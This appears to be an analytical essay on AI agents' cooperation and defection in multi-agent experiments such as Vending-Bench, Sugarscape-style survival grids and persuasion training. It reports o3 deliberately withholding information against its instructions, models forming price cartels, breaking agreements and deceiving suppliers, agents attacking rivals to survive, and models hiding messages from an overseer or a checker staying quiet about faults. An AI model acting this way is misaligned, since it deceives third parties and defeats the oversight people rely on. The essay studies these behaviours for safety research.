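| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

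In normal play, OpenAI's o3 did far worse than the less capable o3-mini. Across all eight models, the correlation between performance and Chatbot Arena rating was only 0.16. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 before we can distinguish it from zero, so this result doesn't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction, but it does show that a high rating doesn't guarantee good teamwork.

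The automated conditions showed that models with similar scores had very different problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when software made the requests and badly when it had to make them itself, so it could share information when requested but was poor at requesting it. o3 did almost perfectly when software answered its requests, so it could request information and finish tasks, but it did badly when the group depended on o3 agents to send what others had requested.

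The researchers count o3-mini as unwilling too, but its results fit that label poorly. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests, which shouldn't happen if it were only reluctant to share. In that condition, it also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it already held every piece, down from 95%. The software asks every holder for every missing piece, so o3-mini may have lost track among the messages. o3 also failed to submit many finished tasks, so even its 15% doesn't measure unwillingness alone.

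The agents' private thoughts, which they wrote down every round, help distinguish o3 from o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these thoughts for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 0.1% of o3-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". In the same runs, o3-mini finished only about 27 tasks on average, so it could do very badly without writing anything about holding back. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasons may not be its real ones, but together with the automated tests, the thoughts are good evidence that o3 was withholding on purpose and weak evidence that o3-mini was.

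### What a small bonus changed

In another condition, agents received $1,000 for each piece they sent, a tenth of the payment for a task. Completed tasks rose from 34 to 100 for o3 and from 79 to 137 for GPT-5 mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared readily, hardly changed.

o3 seems to have given more weight to its own payoff than to the objective in its instructions. But the researchers also left the payoffs unchanged and told the models to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could. This raised o3's output by 83% and GPT-5 mini's by 99%, and for GPT-5 mini the gain was larger than the bonus produced. So some of the shortfall came from failing to turn a general goal into specific actions. The bonus may have helped partly for the same reason, since paying an agent for an action is also a way of telling it what to do.

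In a third change, the researchers hid the other agents' revenues, in case the board was encouraging competition. GPT-5 mini improved by 49% and o3 by 22%, while Claude Sonnet 4 got 15% worse. The researchers removed public system messages and the agents' record of their own thoughts at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from hiding the revenues.

### Whether training explains the withholding

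o3's instructions told it to help the group, and the payoffs gave it no direct reward for refusing. By elimination, the explanation might lie in its training. This isn't saying much yet, because training shapes everything a model does. To be testable, the explanation has to name a signal and predict when withholding will appear.

o3 may have learned to bargain from human text. The game is set in a company where colleagues want things from each other, and people write a great deal about negotiating at work. Or its developers may have rewarded it for completing tasks alone and never for helping another agent. This is plausible because Piche and colleagues showed that training on individual reward can remove a language model's cooperative habits. But reinforcement learning on reasoning problems can't be enough by itself, since DeepSeek-R1 had such training too and only 2.7% of its thoughts contained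 the language of deliberate withholding.

Researchers could test whether learned associations explain o3's behavior by keeping the rules and replacing the company with a setting unrelated to trade. If the talk of leverage disappeared and sharing rose, learned associations would be a good explanation. To test whether training reward can explain such behavior, they could train two copies of an open model on the same tasks, scoring one on its own completed tasks and the other on the group's. If only the individually scored copy later withheld information under the unchanged prompt, its training reward would be responsible in the same sense as in Gathering. They could also compare a model's successive training stages, as Liu and colleagues did for social dilemmas, though only OpenAI could supply o3's earlier versions.

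### Instructions to make money

When a model's instructions favour selfish behaviour, we have less need to explain that behaviour by its training. One example is *Vending-Bench 2*, a business simulation run by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. A model operates a vending machine for one simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. In the multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

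In July 2026, the Arena contestants were Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when the wholesale price was $1.50. After the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol promptly cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the new price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified. The management accepted complaints throughout the test but never acted on them.

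A rough calculation shows why a seller might be tempted to undercut the others. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine, and split evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each of the three sellers makes $6.50 a day. A seller that undercuts the others by one cent makes $19.20 a day until they respond. If they just match its price the next day, each seller then makes $6.40 a day, so the one that undercut gains $12.70 on the first day and loses ten cents a day afterwards. To deter undercutting, the others would have to cut their prices much further.

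Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena runs and broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also threatened rivals with price wars and invented cheaper offers to get discounts from suppliers. It still finished behind GPT-5.6 Sol, with TechFeed giving final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5's record of $11,182, which some reports link to its cartels, came from the single-player test, where it had no rivals to collude with.

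How much the broken agreements reveal depends on the exact goal the models were given. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes the goal in the July run as making more money than the other models, while Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the goal in the single-player test as making as much money as possible. A seller told to make as much as possible may do best by keeping a cartel going, because high prices benefit all the sellers, but a seller told to beat its rivals gains nothing from profits that everyone shares equally. When the goal is to beat rivals, the contest is not a social dilemma, for the same reason that competitive Pong isn't one, and the goal favours making an agreement and being the first to break it.

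If TechRepublic's description is right, the broken agreements are what we would expect from a model that follows instructions and has no strong disposition against breaking promises, so they aren't evidence that it would betray its partners under a different goal. The lies to suppliers are more troubling because they harmed parties outside the contest, though the models had identified the setting as a simulation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think the models' awareness of the simulation is a reason to dismiss the results, because nobody has shown that current models reliably distinguish a game from real life.

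### Different models with the same goal

Andon Labs compares different models given the same goal of making money. These comparisons show how much behaviour varies between models, but not how a different instruction would change it.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels and earned less than its predecessors, and that the testers found no deception or power-seeking. Its successor in these tests, Claude Fable 5, was more aggressive. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in a separate set of business simulations, price-fixing cartels formed in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also dealt with the other agents much more, which the testers suggest could explain part of the difference.

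By September 2026, the pattern had changed again. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude, but Andon Labs found that all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 in the single-player test, well above Opus 5's record, so a model can evidently do well at business without colluding.

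An earlier experiment makes it even harder to explain the behavior by the profit goal alone. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Its system prompt included the words "Your task is to generate profits". Yet customers talked it into giving them discount codes, and Anthropic found that it sold some items at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost. Incompetence explains part of this, but a model acting mainly for profit wouldn't have let customers talk down prices it had already quoted. Its training therefore probably pushed it toward pleasing customers more strongly than its instructions pushed it toward making money.

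### Scarcity without a stated goal

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes the closest language-model parallel to Gathering. It puts models on a grid based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for food. Agents use energy as they act and die when it runs out. They can gather more energy, share it, reproduce or attack. An attack kills the other agent and takes its energy, whereas a tagged rival in Gathering always comes back.

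The prompt gave the agents no goal, but it wasn't neutral. It told them that they would die without energy and could "attack and kill other agents" to get more. It also showed each agent its age in "steps survived" and a list of its descendants. A model could easily infer from these details that it was supposed to survive and multiply. In preliminary tests, the researchers softened "attack and kill" to "attack" and saw similar behaviour, so the original phrase alone probably didn't cause it.

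In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still used one unit per step, so each could last about 20 steps, or up to about 40 if it killed the other immediately. The table shows how often agents attacked or shared, and how often they attacked when the prompt also contained the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, with the game sentence |
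|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |

All these rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, chance alone would produce a gap between the two prompts as large as GPT-4o's about 8% of the time.

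Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models pick up survival habits from human text, and that larger models are more aggressive. The table gives little support for the claim about size, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Learning from human text is a reasonable explanation for GPT-4o's attacks, but Claude 3.5 Haiku also learned from human text and usually gave energy away. Later training may explain this difference, and may also explain the differences between developers' models in social dilemmas.

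The sentence about being in a game didn't change the energy rules or the models' training, and it didn't state a goal. The researchers took GPT-4o's response as a sign that its attacks reflected a real survival instinct, which weakened when it thought it was only playing. But the sentence may equally have changed GPT-4o's guess about what the user wanted. Either way, energy wasn't this model's reward in the sense that apples were the reward in Gathering, where telling a trained network that it was in a game would have had no effect.

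### Where the stated objective stops explaining

For each result, we can now ask whether a model that only followed its instructions would have behaved that way, and whether a model that only maximised its own payoff would have done so.

| Behaviour | Stated objective | Game payoff |
|---|---|---|
| o3 withholds information | Against | No direct effect |
| Models deceive suppliers | For, if the lie pays | For, if the lie pays |
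| Models break price agreements | For, if the goal is to beat rivals | For, if rivals respond weakly |
| GPT-4o attacks its neighbour | None given | For |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku gives energy away | None given | Against |

The stated objective explains well why models in Vending-Bench looked for profitable tricks, but not why some used cartels and others didn't. Its effect there also can't be separated from the effect of the payoff, because the instructions told the models to pursue the payoff. The stated objective can't explain o3's withholding at all, since that went against its instructions, and it can't explain the results of the scarcity test, where the models had to supply their own goal.

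Masumori and Ikegami also ran a test where an instruction conflicted with survival. They told agents to fetch treasure from the north of the grid and warned them that they would soon die if they crossed the poison in the way. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had attacked its neighbour in half of the scarcity trials. Since it walked into the poison when told to, those attacks more likely came from how it filled in a missing goal than from a fixed preference for its own survival.

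## What the experiments imply for advanced AI systems

If an instruction can make Gemini 2.5 Pro walk into poison, how an advanced system treats others will depend heavily on who trains and instructs it. In most of the experiments, one research team scored all the agents and could have scored them differently. Outside the laboratory, many firms and users will choose goals for their own systems, and some systems will be much more powerful than the systems or people they deal with. These systems will also affect people who have no part in the interaction. Any of these differences could make a prediction based on the games wrong.

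### Who sets the reward

If selfish scoring causes defection, designers can prevent it, but they may not want to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The assistant serves its user perfectly, but if enough people have one, the restaurants fill up with bookings that nobody intends to keep, and everyone finds it harder to get a table. Each user is still better off with the assistant than without it, so the users face a social dilemma that more obedient assistants wouldn't solve.

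Hammond and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its owner isn't enough to make a group of systems safe. They also doubt that changing agents' objectives will help much if self-interested companies develop the agents independently. This is a problem for reward exchange, which worked for Willis and colleagues partly because they could impose it on every agent.

### Rewarding models for winning customers

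In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models are trained on their success with an audience. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: advertising a product, campaigning for a candidate and posting about a news story. Each model wrote two messages about each item. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini with different biographies, read both, wrote down their thoughts and chose one.

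El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts. Neither method rewarded false claims as such, and the models had instructions to stay truthful.

The trained models then competed with their untrained versions on new items. After training with text feedback, Llama won about 56% of the sales contests and 55% of the election contests. Qwen won 57.5% of the social media contests but barely more than half of the sales contests. GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct, and the table shows how often it found any before and after this training.

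| Misconduct | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but the relative increases that El and Zou emphasise make the changes sound larger than they are. Their most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. Qwen's rise in misrepresentation amounts to about 4 more sales pitches out of 1,024. Their abstract also pairs some figures from different training runs. For example, the 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained by the simpler method, but the 14% rise in deceptive marketing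 comes from Llama trained with text feedback.

Misconduct and success didn't always rise together either. Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any more, and Llama spread less disinformation on social media while winning more readers. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age and income, misrepresentation and populism again rose on average, while disinformation in campaigns didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

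People also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to real readers, but not that false claims caused it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and might penalise fabrications, which would weaken the incentive to make things up.

These results fit the view that reward design causes the problem, since the reward was based on the audience's choices and ignored any harm from misleading them. They also show that telling a model to be truthful doesn't fully protect against a training signal that encourages the opposite. But El and Zou didn't try a reward that penalised false claims, so we don't know how much persuasiveness a developer would have to give up to avoid the problem.

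### Whether competition favours selfish systems

A careful developer could add such a penalty, but competitors might not. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that selection could then produce selfish systems even if many developers try to build kind ones.

Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions, because companies will customise them, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. If one company told its system not to break the law and another told its system not to get caught, the second system would have more options and would do better whenever breaking the law was profitable and nobody noticed. Other companies would then copy it, so weak constraints would spread.

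Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. His argument therefore doesn't depend on intelligence making agents uncaring. It also doesn't depend on most designers choosing selfish rewards, because the designs that outcompete others will become common whatever most designers wanted.

The strength of this pressure depends on what customers, courts and competitors reward. A company that loses money when its system lies has a reason to replace it with an honest one. But selection removes misconduct only if somebody detects it. Hendrycks accepts that being useful helps a system spread, but points out that merely appearing useful can help too. He compares this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions only during official tests.

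Experimental evidence on selection is mixed. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude models kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 populations began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%. So selection doesn't always destroy cooperation, and the result depends on the model it starts from. But the experiment tested populations of one model at a time, while Hendrycks worries about cooperative systems having to compete with less scrupulous ones.

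Deception doesn't always win. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models bid against each other for work, and most deceived by default. Telling them that deception was allowed raised the paper's measure of deception density in GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78 but didn't help GPT-5 win, so selection among those bids would not have favored the extra deception. However, these agents hadn't yet adapted to the competition, and the paper goes on to describe how repeated interaction amplifies deception.

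### What developers and institutions can change

Developers train models to behave well as well as to win, and sometimes prevent customers from undoing that training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on election messages, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but they found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media. Companies can protect a model's good conduct, but in this case they did so only where the political risk was obvious.

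Institutions can also make misconduct unprofitable without changing an agent's objective. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player always gains 1 point by defecting. If an authority detects a defection with probability $q$ and imposes a fine of $f$ points, a selfish player does better by cooperating when $qf > 1$. A fine of just over 1 point is enough if the authority catches every defector, but the fine must exceed 5 points if it catches one in five.

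Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI much as they regulate aviation, where an agency must approve new aircraft. Deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years. He adds that AI rules should come before accidents, unlike most aviation rules. He accepts that unprecedented international coordination could stop the competition that drives selection, but he doesn't expect this to happen by default.

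Changing institutions can make conduct worse as well as better. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* reports twelve experiments in which models from six families worked under different arrangements, such as wages, oversight and elections. Most models, including reliably honest ones, shifted towards making deals when they earned a salary or towards deception when they were anonymous. A developer that tests a model under one arrangement therefore can't assume it will behave well under another. In Vending-Bench, nobody enforced the complaints procedure, so it gave the sellers no reason to keep their word.

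### Whether selfish training spreads

A system that a company trains to maximise its sales might also behave selfishly when it isn't selling. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think so in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, including the answer that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

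The same effect appeared in other models, including one from Alibaba, but Nature Asia notes that it is still unclear how the behaviour spreads. It also spreads unevenly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, so what the model had already learned seems to affect which answers become misaligned.

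The experiment by Betley and colleagues is only indirect evidence about social dilemmas, because they trained their model on examples of harmful code and didn't reward it for beating a partner. Secretly giving somebody unsafe code is also a clear betrayal, while claiming all the coins in a splitting game is a legal move. A model could therefore learn from the code that it should act like a malicious assistant, but learn from the game only that this game rewards large claims.

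*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) provides a closer test. It fine-tuned one version of a language model to play economic games selfishly and another to play them with moral preferences. The training also changed their choices in dilemmas about driverless cars and in a pricing game with two sellers. When the prompt emphasised competition, the selfish version charged the Nash equilibrium price, and the moral version charged significantly less.

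This suggests that preferences learned in games can carry over to other decisions. But the selfish version competed on price, which is good for customers and nothing like the general malice that Betley and colleagues found. The moral version's behavior is more surprising, because if it had learned only to help the other player, it should have kept prices high to avoid taking business from its rival.

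Researchers could test directly whether training a model to play selfishly changes its behavior outside games. They could ask the models that Piche and colleagues trained to play greedily, and copies rewarded for both players' points, the kind of unrelated questions that Betley and colleagues used. If only the greedy models gave harmful answers, selfish scoring in games would be a much more serious warning about advanced systems. If neither group did, developers would have less reason to fear that training a system to compete in one market will affect everything else it does.

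### When one side can't retaliate

A discount factor of one third can sustain cooperation in the standard prisoner's dilemma, assuming that retaliation always works. But a much more powerful agent might be able to block retaliation, hide what it did, or keep taking what it wants.

The following calculation is an illustration, not an experimental result. Suppose that retaliation against a defector succeeds with probability $p$, so that the defector gets P in later rounds. Otherwise the defector continues to get T. Cooperating is at least as good for the stronger agent when

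$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} \ge T + \frac{\gamma\left[pP + (1-p)T\right]}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \gamma p \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The less likely retaliation is to succeed, the more patient the stronger agent has to be:

| Chance that retaliation succeeds (p) | Lowest discount factor that supports cooperation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
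| 35% | 0.95 |
| Below one third | None |

At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 30 points. Defecting is worth 13 points if retaliation always succeeds, 26.5 if it succeeds half the time, and 34.6 if it succeeds one time in five. The agent's goal and patience are the same in all three cases, but in the last one it should defect.

The weaker side may also have less to offer. If cooperating with it is worth only 2.5 points per round instead of 3, the product of the discount factor and the chance of retaliation has to reach one half to sustain cooperation. Hendrycks thinks reciprocity might work between humans and AI systems about as capable as we are, but he expects much more capable systems to gain little from cooperating with us, just as we rarely cooperate with ravens. Those systems could still gain from cooperating with each other, so they might treat one another well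 and ignore us.

But courts, regulators and other AI systems can also punish a defector, and $p$ then depends on their power instead of the victim's. Hendrycks proposes that cooperative AI systems band together, with human help, to restrain any that try to take control. He admits that this fails if one system is stronger than all the others combined, and that it would be catastrophic if the group turned against humans.

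Unequal power could also matter long before any system is stronger than humanity. Hammond and colleagues warn that people with better agents, or more of them, might exploit people with worse ones, creating a world in which "might makes right". They note that some newer models perform better when given more computing power during use, so richer users may be able to buy more capable agents to represent them. They suggest subsidising access to AI and building agents that can withstand pressure from more powerful ones.

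The calculation assumes an agent that cares only about its own points and works out the best reply. Trained systems don't always behave that way. The Advantage Alignment agents, for example, cooperated even with players who never retaliate. But Byrnes would expect this cooperation to fade if a system learns from its own results for long enough.

### People outside the game

Agents that cooperate with each other can still harm everybody else, as sellers do when they learn to keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues therefore treat collusion and conflict as separate kinds of failure. Remedies for conflict can make collusion worse, because agents that are better at building trust and punishing defectors are also better at keeping a cartel together.

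Safety measures are vulnerable to the same problem. Some developers plan to have one AI system check another's work, which only helps if the checker reports what it finds. If a developer scored both systems on the number of tasks they completed together, the checker would lose reward by reporting a fault. Keeping quiet would be cooperation between the two systems, and they would get the top score on a standard measure of how well they treat each other.

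Greater capability may make this kind of cooperation easier to hide. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and others in which one language model had to hide a message in ordinary text so that a partner could read it but an equally capable overseer wouldn't notice it. GPT-2 couldn't do it, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time, and GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time. The researchers had told the models to hide the messages, so the results show that the ability to collude grew, but not that the models became more inclined to collude. These models are also old now.

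Cooperation can also fail in ways that harm outsiders. Hammond and colleagues report on GovSim, a test in which 15 language models managed a shared fishing lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models prevented the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. If companies put such agents in charge of real fisheries or water supplies, people who never used the agents would bear much of the loss.

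A reward that counts effects on outsiders is much harder to design than one that adds up two players' points in a game. The designer has to identify who is affected and measure what happens to them, and some of the harm may appear only years later. With outside rules, the designer doesn't have to build all of this into the reward, but somebody still has to detect the harm.

### What each position predicts and recommends

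The three explanations of defection lead to different expectations about more advanced systems.

| Main cause of defection | What to expect from advanced systems | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capable optimisation | Systems find more ways to profit from harm, and stop cooperating when they no longer need their partners | Limit their power and independence until somebody can give them a lasting concern for others |
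| Selfish rewards | Systems use their ability to serve whoever the reward counts, so greater capability can make them more cooperative | Count other people's results in training, and penalise harm to outsiders |
| Learning method and co-players | Systems with the same reward behave differently depending on how and with whom they learned | Train them with varied partners that reciprocate, and test them in groups |

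Developers can follow much of this advice together, but following only one part can be dangerous. A developer who concentrates on rewards might produce agents that cooperate with each other but are easy for a selfish newcomer to exploit, like the agents Piche and colleagues trained on summed points. Training with partners that retaliate helps with this, but gives an agent no reason to avoid exploiting those who can't retaliate. Limiting a system's power makes retaliation against it more likely to succeed, but doesn't stop equally powerful systems from colluding against the public.

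A good test result also means something different under each position. Suppose a new model cooperates in every social dilemma that its developer tries. If selfish rewards are the main cause of defection, this is encouraging as long as the model's training goals stay the same after release. Someone who thinks defection depends mainly on co-players would want to see the model with unfamiliar partners, including weak ones, before being reassured. Someone who expects ruthless strategies would learn little, because a ruthless agent would also cooperate while its partners could punish it.

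Hammond and colleagues make policy recommendations that don't depend on settling this dispute. They want developers to test AI systems together, because companies currently evaluate them mostly in isolation. Rival companies may be reluctant to do this for commercial reasons, so governments might have to organise it. Hammond and colleagues also propose identifiers for AI agents, which would make it easier to monitor them and establish trust. Companies have good reason to build tools that make their agents more useful, but less reason to pay for monitoring and incident reporting, which may need public support.

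Some of the measures come from markets that already have automated traders. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too sharply, and reducing the smallest allowed price step may weaken the incentive to collude. Legal liability would give owners a broader reason to care about the harm their agents do to others, but it isn't yet clear how it would work. A court may find that neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or could reasonably have expected it. If several agents caused the harm together, the court would also have to decide how much each owner should pay.
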